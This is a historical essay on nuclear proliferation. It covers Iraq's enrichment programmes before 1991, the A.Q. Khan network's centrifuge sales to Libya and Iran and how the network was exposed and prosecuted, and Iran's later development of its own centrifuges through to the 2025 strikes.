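Foreign help had begun to decline before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Interatom cancelled its courses for 1990 because the West German government had become suspicious, and problems with a German export licence delayed a rotor-making machine by several months. The UN embargo that followed the invasion stopped most of the remaining help. The rotor-making machine got as far as Jordan, which refused to let it through. Schaab was due to train Iraqis in the technique that autumn, but both sides said the course never took place.

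The team at Rashdiya then had to rely on what it already had. Only about 20 of its 50 or so rotors were good enough to use, and by January 1991 it had not managed to make the missing parts itself. Albright wrote that Iraq knew how to make the rotors "at least in theory".

| | Electromagnetic separation | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | 1982 | August 1987 |
| First run with uranium | January 1986 | July 1990 |
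| Equipment by January 1991 | 8 of 90 planned separators at Tarmiya, plus experimental machines | Two test stands, no cascade |
| Enriched uranium | About 1,300 grams, nearly all low-enriched | None kept |
| Main foreign contribution | Published American research, Yugoslav construction | German drawings, parts, training and advice |

The electromagnetic programme was ahead in output, but Albright considered the centrifuge programme Iraq's most successful attempt to make bomb material, because even marginal success would have given Iraq a significant supply of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors believed the centrifuge team was close to being able to build and run a reliable machine.

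Iraq's only other source of highly enriched uranium was the research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had lawfully supplied, which was under IAEA inspection. In August 1990 Kamel ordered his scientists to use this fuel to produce a bomb within six months. Some of the uranium needed further enrichment. Ubeidy's group was to build a cascade of about 50 centrifuges for this, but could not get the parts because of the embargo. Work on the bomb itself was about a year behind schedule. Several inspectors thought Iraq might have completed a device by the end of 1991, though they considered the estimate highly uncertain. The bombing began on 17 January 1991, before the Iraqis had extracted any uranium from the fuel.

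### How near Iraq was

Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. She explains this in terms of state capacity, the ability of a country's institutions to plan, carry out and review complicated work. Saddam had weakened those institutions to protect his own power, and rival agencies spent days blaming each other for delays. But unlike Libya, Iraq still had enough scientists and functioning organisations to use foreign help once Kamel allowed it.

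According to a 2013 review from the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that Kamel exposed the centrifuge work to foreign scrutiny by buying on the black market, and intimidated his scientists with impossible deadlines. Hymans points out that after ten years and a billion dollars, the centrifuges had not accumulated any enriched uranium.

In September 1989 Schaab told Ubeidy that he could not deliver a set of items on Iraq's schedule. Ubeidy, shaking with fear, begged him to sign anyway, because otherwise his superiors would "cut off my head". Schaab signed after a colleague from H+H privately assured him that he did not have to meet the dates.

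The missing enriched uranium is weaker evidence. The Iraqis were testing a single machine, and they deliberately mixed the little uranium it enriched back in with the rest. They first enriched uranium 23 months after receiving the first German drawings, while Pakistan took about 28 months from Khan's return. Pakistan then needed at least five more years to produce enough for a weapon. At that pace, Iraq would have had enough in about 1995. Albright estimated that Iraq's two routes together would have yielded enough for a first weapon by the same year. The head of the centrifuge programme was less optimistic, and told Albright that 1,000 machines would not have been running before 1997 or 1998.

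All of these dates depend on Iraq continuing to get foreign parts, and West Germany was already becoming more careful before the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer's case is persuasive on whether Iraq could use what it bought, but it is less certain that Iraq could have kept buying.

### Why chemical weapons were easier to buy

Iraq got much further with chemical weapons, although it initially depended just as heavily on foreigners. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) reports that in the early 1980s Iraq could make neither the process equipment nor the precursors, the chemicals used to produce the agents. It set up a large programme in 1981, during its war with Iran, under the name of a state pesticide company. By the end of 1984 it had made hundreds of tons of agent. Iraq declared that it had produced about 3,850 tons in ten years and used more than 101,000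 chemical munitions in combat. Inspectors could not fully verify these totals because Iraq had fired most of the weapons and said it had destroyed the records.

Foreign contractors designed most of the plants where Iraq made chemical weapons, though not as weapons plants, and about 95% of the precursors came from abroad. Both findings are from *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission for Iraq. Foreign companies also sold Iraq tens of thousands of shells and rockets, some specially designed to carry chemical agents.

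Buying worked better for chemical weapons mainly because an army can use a poor one. Iraq's agents were not good enough to store as a reserve, but its forces could fire them soon after production. The Office of Technology Assessment's contrast between chemical and nuclear weapons held in Iraq, where a chemical plant that ran badly still armed troops, while the separators at Tarmiya, which also ran badly, gave Iraq no usable nuclear weapon.

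Civilian industry helped Iraq's chemical programme too. Many companies knew how to design and build chemical plants, so Iraq could buy a whole plant with much of the necessary skill built into it. Iraqi military chemists had also been practising on a small scale since 1971. No comparable trade existed in enrichment plants, so Iraq had to assemble its centrifuge programme from drawings, components and the services of a few individuals.

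Timing also mattered, because Iraq had working chemical plants by the time international controls covered dual-use chemical goods in the middle of the decade. Several governments began to license exports in 1984, after UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used in the war, and in 1985 a number of them formed the Australia Group to coordinate their rules. Iraq's biological programme did not try to buy production equipment until the late 1980s. Those attempts failed, and it had to rely largely on equipment from civilian sites.

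The late export controls still hurt the chemical weapons programme because every batch needs fresh precursors. Iraq ran short even though it obtained more than 1,000 tons through intermediaries. After 1988 it started projects to make the most important precursors itself, but the 1991 war interrupted them.

### What inspectors found in 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear materials and facilities. Iraq's first declaration left out every enrichment plant. Hansard (1991) records a British minister telling the Commons that the first inspectors arrived on 15 May and a second team on 22 June. The Iraqis had buried much of the separation equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by truck. At one military camp, guards kept the second team at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel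 fired warning shots. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of IAEA reports, calls the electromagnetic enrichment programme and its size the major discovery.

In September inspectors seized a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and held them for about six hours, but the inspectors kept enough to prove that Iraq had built a site for developing and making nuclear weapons. Iraq concealed much of the centrifuge work until Kamel defected in 1995. The IAEA eventually found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

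Some of the violations had taken place in facilities that the IAEA was monitoring, where Iraq had separated small amounts of plutonium. At a 1991 meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the Australian delegate described Iraq's deliberate breach of its safeguards agreement as the first in the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The route that relied least on foreign suppliers was the greatest surprise. Exporters did not need licences for the main equipment, so officials had few applications that might have alerted them. Iraq had also buried the power lines at Tarmiya to conceal how much electricity the plant used.

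The centrifuge purchases had left clearer evidence. Some MAN employees knew by September 1988 that Stemmler and Busse were helping an Arab country. In July 1989 German police detained both men and two others, questioned them all day and released them without charge, and the help to Iraq continued. One of the four recalled that the police mainly wanted to know whether they had filed the proper export applications.

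Governments had also knowingly approved military exports. In early 1988 American officials licensed machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million for an Iraqi buyer whose application mentioned work on rocket casings, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. The buyer was purchasing for Iraq's Scud missile programme. Officials willing to equip Iraq's conventional arms industry had less reason to question its orders, and H+H was supplying both missile and centrifuge work at the same time.

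After the war, inspectors pieced together Iraq's chemical, biological and missile purchases. UNMOVIC reported that their main source at first was the governments of the supplier countries, although some of those governments would not disclose how much help Iraq had received. In 1992 the nuclear supplier states agreed to control dual-use goods as well.

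## The Khan network and its Libyan customer, 1984–2003

In October 1990, two months after the UN embargo cut Iraq off from its German suppliers, an intermediary for A.Q. Khan approached Iraqi intelligence. He said Khan would provide a weapon design, help with enrichment, and order whatever Iraq needed from western Europe through a company in Dubai. The intelligence officers thought Khan wanted money. Scientists in the weapons programme suspected a trap and asked to see a sample, but the war started three months later and they never received one. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes the Iraqi memos, which UN inspectors found after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995.

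### From buying to selling

After Pakistan replaced its P-1 centrifuges with the more advanced P-2, Khan could sell the used P-1s as well as surplus components he had ordered in the 1980s.

Khan's suppliers had their own reasons to look for new customers. Corera (2006), in *Shopping for Bombs*, found that Khan was not present for the first major sale, to Iran in 1987, and received less than a quarter of the proceeds. Corera, then the BBC's security correspondent, thinks that European businessmen who had made money from Pakistan largely drove the deal.

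Money accounts for the businessmen's motives better than for Khan's. Corera points out that Khan could have grown rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's programme without the risk of selling abroad. He thinks Khan resented a system that reserved the bomb for a few countries and wanted to break it. Albright and Hinderstein put profit first but also cite pan-Islamic feeling. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that some of Khan's associates also supplied the centrifuge programme of India, Pakistan's main enemy, so those associates clearly did not share that feeling.

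### Who did what

American and British intelligence officers asked Malaysia's Special Branch for help in November 2003. Three months later, the country's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a detailed account of the network. The organiser was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. He took over his family's company when his father died in 1985, won contracts to sell air conditioning to Khan's laboratory, and got to know the Europeans who supplied the laboratory's centrifuge parts. For the Libyan order, he went with Khan to meetings with Libyan officials in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai, found manufacturers, arranged shipping and paid suppliers.

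Much of the police account rests on what Tahir told investigators. He described a loose network with no head or deputy head. This description served his interests, because others called him Khan's right hand.

Most of the engineers had worked with Khan since Pakistan was building its own plant. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss mechanical engineer, had parts for Libya made by several European companies and sent them through Dubai. His son Marco owned a company that imported machine tools, and his other son, Urs, oversaw production in Malaysia. Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for the vacuum equipment maker Leybold Heraeus, was responsible for the system that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off. He worked with Gerhard Wisser, whose firm near Johannesburg had long been Leybold's local agent. Wisser had supplied Pakistan from 1986 to 1995, according to a statement by the chairman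 of South Africa's non-proliferation council, *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (Minty, 2007).

Tahir also named Peter Griffin, a British trader whom no court has convicted. Tahir said Griffin drew up the plan for Libya's workshop, supplied a lathe and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use it. Two Turkish engineers supplied electrical and other equipment.

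The Libyan order was far larger than anything the network had handled before. Each P-2 centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 10,000 machines would need about a million parts. The network decided to make the parts outside Pakistan.

### The Malaysian factory

Tahir first planned to make components in Turkey. In 2001 he took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering, a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil services company, and presented it as an order for the oil and gas industry. The factory had about 30 permanent staff. According to the police, its records show that it made 14 types of component, although elsewhere in their report they give the number as 12. Between December 2002 and August 2003 it sent four shipments to Dubai under a single order worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million).

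Urs Tinner joined the factory as a consultant in April 2002. He took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part, and told them he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003, and the police were told that he took the hard disk from his computer and his own personnel file with him.

The staff were unlikely to guess what they were making. The metal they used needed no export licence, and similar parts are used in water treatment and petrochemical plants. The police showed photographs of the finished components to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The police had an interest in this finding, since they were arguing that neither the company nor Malaysia had broken any law. Albright and Rietz, however, list the company's directors and employees among the participants who were never prosecuted.

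Makers elsewhere knew more about what their equipment was for. The South African engineer who built Lerch's system had worked in his country's enrichment programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, he admitted knowing the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he had not known the plant was in Libya. Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges at first told the court that the equipment was for purifying water.

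Dividing the work this way concealed its purpose, but it also meant that no firm in the network could make a centrifuge. The Malaysian factory could not make the rotating parts, the hardest ones to make, and the police said that no factory in the country could build a complete machine. A workshop that doesn't know what its parts are for also can't test whether they work with parts made elsewhere. The IAEA found that the know-how had come from one source, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing in other countries. The Libyans would have had to assemble a million parts into working centrifuges, with whatever help Khan's people gave them.

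The plan for the workshop in Libya may have made this worse. Albright and Hinderstein understood that the workshop would make additional centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000. Tahir told the police that it was meant to make components that Libya could not obtain from abroad. If he was right, Libya would have had to make the parts that experienced foreign firms could not or would not supply.

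### What Pakistan's government knew

Khan's own statements don't settle whether he acted for his government. In February 2004 he said publicly that he had acted alone, which spared the government embarrassment, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. He later claimed to have followed orders, which helped to restore his reputation.

The centrifuges that reached Libya in 1997 were Pakistani surplus, and the two P-2 centrifuges that followed in 2000 also came from Pakistan. Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium hexafluoride and more centrifuges went from Pakistan to Libya by air in 2001 and 2002. The IAEA traced the hexafluoride's route but could not confirm its origin. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) names North Korea as the source of nuclear material sent to Libya.

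People inside Khan's laboratory must have helped to move the centrifuges. But Khan had been moving secret cargo for the state since the 1970s, so officials who let his crates through may have assumed that these also carried state cargo. That possibility weakens the evidence against the government. Corera thinks Pakistan gave Khan wide freedom to do whatever the programme needed, which is different from ordering a particular sale.

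Khan's deal with Libya looks more like private business than his trade with North Korea does. Pakistan obtained missile technology from North Korea, so its officials had a reason to approve that exchange. Pakistan is not known to have gained anything comparable from Libya, whose money went to Khan's associates and suppliers. Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan acted without his government's authority in his dealings with Libya and Iran, and exceeded what it had approved with North Korea.

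Pakistan's later behaviour is hard to interpret. It let the IAEA put written questions to Khan but did not let foreign investigators interview him before he died in 2021. It would have had reason to keep him quiet if it had ordered the sales, but also if it was protecting its own weapons secrets and a very popular man. But in 2005 it gave the IAEA centrifuge components, which helped inspectors confirm that traces of enriched uranium found in Libya had arrived on imported equipment. Most likely, the government neglected to supervise Khan and did not direct the Libyan sale.

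### Two decades of Libyan purchases

Braut-Hegghammer's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, published by the Wilson Center, dates Libya's pursuit of nuclear weapons to 1970. Most of what is known about its purchases comes from the IAEA, which checked Libya's statements against inspections, shipping documents and interviews with members of the network. Libya at first dated its dealings with Khan from 1995, and admitted to earlier contacts only after members of the network told the agency about them in 2007. In *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Crail saw no sign that Libya had left out these contacts to keep part of the programme.

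Libya already had uranium concentrate from Niger but still had to convert it into uranium hexafluoride. A Belgian entity supplied a basic design for a conversion plant in 1982, but Libya never built it. The Japanese modular plant that Libya ordered in 1984 could not make hexafluoride. According to an IAEA report of August 2004, most of the plant's equipment arrived in 1994 and one module never came, but a later IAEA report dates the acquisition to 1986. Libya had also arranged for students to train abroad in the relevant chemistry, and four attended three months of a planned year-long course.

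The intermediary who arranged the Japanese plant also sold Libya designs for extracting plutonium. Engineers in Germany drew them in 1986. They knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they did not know who the client was. The drawings that reached Libya lacked the core and most sensitive parts, and no equipment followed.

Libya turned down Khan's first offer in 1984, but senior officials met him again between 1989 and 1991 and agreed to buy the technology for the L-1, the IAEA's name for Libya's version of the P-1 centrifuge. By January 1991 they had design documents and some components, but no complete machine. They decided that Khan's information was not worth what they had paid. Libya appointed a scientific committee to evaluate the drawings only in February 1991, after it had made the deal. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo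 on Libya. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, and some of it later went to Iran.

Libya restarted the programme in July 1995 and returned to Khan. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 machines and components for another 200. It had run its first successful test of a single machine by October 2000, about 40 months after deliveries began. Late that year its technicians began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. They had completed none of them by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. By its own account, Libya never put uranium into any of the machines.

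Long before those cascades were ready, Libya had ordered a much larger plant. In September 2000 it received two L-2 machines, its version of the P-2. According to Albright and Hinderstein, one was not fit to run on uranium hexafluoride. Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, which they estimate could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002. RUSI reports that some of the network's goods were so poor that Khan had to send replacements. The CIA believed that Libya had paid him $100 million, but when its officers mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

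Libya said it had not done anything with the weapon documents it received from the network, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The agency visited research institutes, military workshops and the missile programme before concluding that Libya could not make the components. Albright and Hinderstein add that the weapon in the drawings would not have fitted any missile Libya owned.

| Step | What Libya bought | Position in December 2003 |
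|---|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate | 2,263 tonnes from Niger | Complete |
| Conversion to hexafluoride | Modular plant; about 2 tonnes of hexafluoride | No means of making more |
| Making centrifuges | Workshop; parts for 10,000 L-2s | No rotating parts for the L-2s |
| Running a cascade | 20 L-1s and parts for 200 | Single machines tested, no cascade completed |
| Separating plutonium | Incomplete designs | Empty |
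| Designing and making a weapon | Weapon documents | Empty: no work done, no ability to make the parts |
| Delivery | Short-range missiles | Too small for the weapon in the documents |

Libya's inability to convert uranium concentrate into hexafluoride gets less attention than the missing rotors, but it would have stopped the programme just as surely. If Albright and Hinderstein's estimate of the plant's output is right, the plant would have used up Libya's two tonnes of hexafluoride in about two weeks, even if it extracted every trace of uranium-235. Libya owned enough concentrate to supply the plant for decades, but when the programme ended it still did not have the means of conversion that the network had promised.

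### Why Libya got so little

In CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer blames the Libyan state for the programme's problems, arguing that Gaddafi wanted a "stateless state" and dismantled the institutions that a weapons programme depends on. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, only divided Iraq's institutions against one another. Almost every Libyan initiative stalled soon after it began, mainly because the programme could not find enough people, according to VCDNP (2017), a Vienna research centre that hosted a seminar on her book.

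The IAEA's findings support her. Libya could not produce many of the records and said this was because it had repeatedly reorganised the bodies in charge of the programme between 1986 and 2003. In 2004 it needed several months to rearrange its drums of concentrate so that inspectors could count them, partly because it lacked the necessary equipment.

The pace of the centrifuge work is stronger evidence. Pakistan and Iraq each enriched uranium less than 30 months after getting centrifuge drawings. Libya had bought assembled machines but took 40 months to test one successfully, and that test used no uranium.

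Interrupted deliveries cannot explain why Libya made so little use of the equipment it did receive. The conversion plant remained partly assembled for years. When Libya moved its 20 assembled L-1s and the parts for 200 more in April 2002, it had had them for nearly five years, and the three cascades it had started needed only 92 machines in total. The IAEA does not explain the delay, so some L-1 parts may have been missing or faulty, but Libya did not blame its suppliers for it. Nobody can judge how well Libya would have run a plant that it never received, since the embargo stopped the 1991 deal and the L-2 order was only about three years old when Libya gave up its program.

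Weak motivation is harder to test. Braut-Hegghammer thinks neither Gaddafi nor Saddam made nuclear weapons his first priority. Libya offered to discuss its programme with the United States in the 1990s, so at least some officials considered it negotiable. But Libya also spent at least $100 million and doubled its L-2 order before it had completed a single small cascade. That spending may not reflect Gaddafi's determination, because some officials allegedly profited from the black market deals, and a bigger order would have benefited them whether or not the plant ever worked.

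A more determined leader might have found more engineers and kept them in one organisation for longer, so the explanations based on motivation and capacity partly overlap. Even so, a lack of skill and organisation best explains why Libya could not use the equipment it had up to 2002. After that, the missing rotors would have stopped even a competent buyer.

### Ten more years

Matuq, who led the programme in its final years, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both told Braut-Hegghammer that the programme was five years from being able to build a weapon when it ended. She calls that estimate clearly unrealistic and thinks Libya was very unlikely ever to succeed. The CIA director, George Tenet, said in February 2004 that the network had been "shaving years off" the time Libya and other states needed, according to Voice of America's *CIA Chief Says US, British Intelligence Uncovered Pakistani Nuclear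 Sales Network* (2004). Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant and been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by about 2010.

The disagreement is mostly about the network. Albright and Hinderstein assumed that it would have stayed hidden, delivered everything it had promised, and kept sending people to solve problems. Braut-Hegghammer looked at what the Libyans had achieved with earlier deliveries.

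To make weapons material, Libya still had to secure a supply of hexafluoride, obtain rotors and run a plant. If each step had an 80% chance of success within ten years, independently of the others, Libya would have had about an even chance of producing the material. At 50% for each step, its chance would have been 13%. Building a weapon was a fourth step, which at the same odds lowers the two figures to 41% and 6%. The 80% and 50% are invented, but the calculation shows that Libya needed very good odds at every remaining step to have even a moderate chance of a bomb.

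In 2003 Libya had not yet enriched any uranium. From that stage Pakistan, with its own engineers, had needed at least five more years to produce enough for a weapon. With ten more years and a surviving network, Libya would probably have run small cascades of L-1s. To get an L-2 plant working, it would have needed a source of rotors and foreign operators who stayed, and it showed no sign of being able to make a weapon from the enriched uranium. For most of that decade it would also have had to keep buying from a network that intelligence services had already penetrated.

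### How the network came apart

Corera writes that American and British intelligence began to target the businessmen around Khan in the late 1990s, and that by about 2000 they had a fairly good idea that he had a deal with Libya. They found it harder to decide what to do, and considered sabotaging the production sites in Malaysia but rejected the idea. The work was spread over so many countries that they could not be sure of stopping everyone. Khan was also a national hero in Pakistan, whose help the United States needed against al-Qaeda after September 2001.

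The Tinners became CIA informants. Friedrich Tinner told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact with the agency himself, and the family signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. Press reports said Urs had worked for the agency since 2000 or 2001. If those reports are right, the CIA had a source in the network before the Malaysian factory began production. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report that the CIA also bought valves the family had made for the network. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear, when Tahir was slow to pay them.

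On 4 October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China*, bound for Libya from Dubai, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted and took away five. The Malaysian police list about 25,400 components among the contents, all from the Shah Alam factory. The components included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the L-2 order if each machine needed one.

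The seizure depended on knowing which containers to take. According to Tahir, parts from Turkey were also on board and went on to Libya. Two weeks later he arranged another delivery of Turkish electrical equipment, which also got through. Albright and Hinderstein see the missed parts as a sign that even very good intelligence can be incomplete.

Libya was already negotiating when the ship docked. CIA and British officials had been meeting Libyan representatives in London for months, and a joint team had visited Libya that autumn, according to The Washington Times (2004). It quotes Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, crediting President Bush with persuading Gaddafi that keeping such weapons was dangerous. Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer that they had entered the talks before the invasion of Iraq. They wanted an end to sanctions on the oil industry and a guarantee of the regime's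 security, but they did not get the guarantee.

The talks had begun before the seizure, but the seizure seems to have helped conclude them. It let the Americans and British show what they knew without revealing their sources, as RUSI explains, and it left Gaddafi less room to bargain. Even then, Corera writes, the visiting inspectors found it very hard to get the Libyans to admit to everything. Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and the centrifuge equipment went to the United States the following month.

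Tenet told a Washington audience in February 2004 that CIA spies had penetrated the network over several years and stopped deliveries to Libya, according to O'Clery in *CIA claims it knew of Pakistan network*. In the same speech he was defending his agency over its failure on Iraq's weapons, so he had reason to stress a success. Corera also counts the final operation as a success, but he blames European governments for not noticing earlier that the goods were no longer going only to Pakistan. Those governments had been monitoring the businessmen's phones and order books.

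### Few convictions

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. They report that courts in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa convicted six of them: the three Tinners, Lerch, Wisser and Geiges.

| Person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pardoned; several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Urs Tinner | 50 months, already served before the verdict |
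| Marco Tinner | 41 months, already served before the verdict |
| Friedrich Tinner | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
| Gerhard Wisser | 18 years, suspended; three years' supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | Conditional sentence |

The Tinners' prison terms are those that Swissinfo reported. Wisser also forfeited €2.8 million and 6 million rand.

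The division of labour that had hidden the network's purpose also protected its members in court. A prosecutor had to prove that a supplier knew what a part was for, and the supplier could say he thought it was for an oil company. According to the Arms Control Association, the German government could not show that Lerch knowingly took part in Libya's weapons programme. South African investigators needed three years and help from several countries to disprove the story about water purification.

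Much of the evidence came from intelligence services, which did not want to share it. In the Swiss case, the government had most of the files destroyed. The United States had pressed it to treat the Tinners leniently and not to prosecute the CIA's agents, and ministers hoped the case would collapse without evidence. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that had not been destroyed. The judges considered the sentences in the plea bargain too light, but accepted the deal because a full trial might have ended without any conviction.

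### The files

The Swiss authorities destroyed about 900,000 computer files. Some came from the network's library of designs, which had already begun to spread. From 2002, members in Dubai copied the designs onto compact discs, according to Corera. The IAEA found that some members also had documents on making a weapon, and that part of this material was more up to date than a related document found in Iran.

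The Tinners also had weapon designs and apparently did not tell the CIA, even while it was paying them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008). Swissinfo reported that after the trial, Swiss officials destroyed the remaining copies of the case files under IAEA supervision, except for a few documents on enrichment that they gave to the IAEA.

Another copy of the files would have made very little difference to Libya, but a state with working centrifuges and trained engineers could do much more with them. Investigators never established how many copies the network had made, and Albright and Rietz suspected in 2012 that the Tinners still had some.

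## Iran and North Korea learn to make what they had bought, 1987–2026

The IAEA concluded in 2007 that Libya had originally ordered most of what the Khan network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996. Libya never completed a cascade, but Iran went on to build thousands of its own centrifuges. So did North Korea, which obtained the technology in exchange for missiles.

### What Iran bought

Iran turned to the black market after failing to buy nuclear technology openly. Before the 1979 revolution, it had signed nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with Western suppliers, who did not fulfil them afterwards. In the mid-1980s, Iran asked companies in Argentina, France, Germany and Spain to finish its power reactor at Bushehr, and tried to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. All of these attempts failed. Iran succeeded only in buying the technology for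 converting uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which it got from China.

In 1987 an intermediary gave Iran a one-page handwritten offer of a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines, according to the IAEA (2006). The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation asked the prime minister to approve the purchase of centrifuge technology and keep it fully confidential, and the prime minister agreed within a week. Iran says it took only the drawings and some components of two centrifuges. It also received a document on making uranium metal parts, which it says it had not requested.

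The second sale came in the mid-1990s. Tahir, Khan's associate in Dubai, told the Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. According to the Inspector General of Police, the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which was brought in two briefcases to the flat where Khan stayed in Dubai. Iran told the IAEA that the network had started the negotiations by approaching an Iranian company. The agency could not confirm this, and Iran claimed to have no papers on the offer except shipping documents (IAEA 2005).

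Many of the parts were poor. To make up for them, the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for the more advanced P-2 centrifuge at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA.

### Sixteen years to a cascade

Iran says it assigned only three researchers to centrifuges between 1987 and 1993 and did not ask the network for help with technical problems. For most of the 1990s it struggled to make components and to build P-1s that ran reliably. It added staff after 1997, and around 1998 a university in Tehran joined the research. By the end of the decade Iran had tested P-1s successfully and decided to build an enrichment plant, for which it chose a site at Natanz.

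*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) repeated a report that Iran had assembled 500 working P-1 centrifuges by 1995. The IAEA's later findings make this unlikely. Iranian staff were still sending the network technical questions after 1993, and the agency's information on Iran's purchases was also consistent with a programme in difficulty. But Iran had a reason to understate its early effort, since a small research project looks more innocent than a large one. In 2007 the IAEA was not ready to judge the original purpose of parts of the programme.

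Iran says it left the P-2 drawings unused for even longer, until 2002, because it did not yet have the technical and scientific ability to make centrifuges well. It offered the IAEA no new evidence for this in 2005, but by 2007 the agency had found no credible sign that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or components in the intervening years. If Iran's account is true, the drawings, which cost it nothing extra, were of no use for six years, until its engineers had learned enough from the simpler machine.

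By then Iranian industry could do much of the work. A private company contracted in 2002 to make a modified P-2 found almost everything it needed in Iran, but had to look abroad for bearings, oils and magnets. It obtained 150 magnets and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled. A shortage of magnets could still delay the programme, even though it had already learned to make more difficult parts.

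| Date | Years since first purchase | What Iran could do | What it was importing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0 | Study the design | Drawings and sample components |
| 1994–1996 | 7–9 | Make some parts, with difficulty | Used P-1s and P-1 parts |
| End of the 1990s | About 12 | Run single P-1s successfully | Special metals and vacuum equipment |
| 2002–2003 | 15–16 | Run a small P-1 cascade and make most parts of a P-2 | Magnets, bearings and oils for the P-2 |

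Iran started its first known cascade, of ten centrifuges, in August 2003, about 16 years after its first purchase. By then its own workshops, most of them owned by military companies, were making P-1 components, but they still needed foreign materials.

Growth was much faster after that. By November 2007 Iran had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges in 18 cascades at Natanz and had fed uranium into every cascade. The plant was still processing less uranium than its design allowed. Iran reported enriching to 4.8%, while the highest level in the IAEA's samples was 4.0%.

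Iran knew that the P-1 centrifuge was a poor design. Montgomery dates Iran's first test of a centrifuge based on a new design to 2009, 22 years after its first purchase. Iran had already told the IAEA in November 2007 about mechanical tests, without uranium, of a new generation of machines. Even if those tests count, Iran took at least 20 years to get from a bought design to one that it had substantially changed.

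In 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment meant to keep it at least a year from having enough material for a nuclear weapon, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* (2024), a report by a panel of former American officials and other specialists, found that Iran's advanced centrifuges had made it nearly impossible to restore that one-year margin. At the time, Iran had enough enriched uranium for at least five weapons if it enriched the material further.

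### How the design exposed its buyers

Investigators could learn about Iran's programme without entering the country because Pakistan, Libya and several European businessmen also had the design for its first centrifuges. Had Iran invented the design itself, it could have kept the details secret. The IAEA compared Iran's statements with those of Libyan officials and network members, and established that the shipments Iran received in the mid-1990s had first been meant for Libya.

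IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz in June 2003. They found more that September at a workshop in Tehran, where Iran had refused to let them take samples until August and had altered the site in the meantime. Iran said the traces were already on the equipment when it bought it. To deny that it had made weapons-grade uranium, Iran had to admit that its programme had depended on foreign suppliers.

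Montgomery argues that knowledge of the bought equipment also helped saboteurs, including those behind Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. Stuxnet interfered with the control systems at Natanz to run centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Whoever wrote it had to know how the machines would respond. American specialists had been able to examine the P-1 itself since January 2004, when Libya's centrifuge equipment arrived in the United States. A design unique to Iran would have been harder to attack, and the saboteurs' advantage should have shrunk as Iran moved to centrifuges no other state had.

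Iran kept learning after its exposure, and by the time inspectors and saboteurs could act on what they knew, Iranian workshops could replace broken centrifuges. After an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, Iran decided to rebuild it underground.

### The strikes and what followed

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

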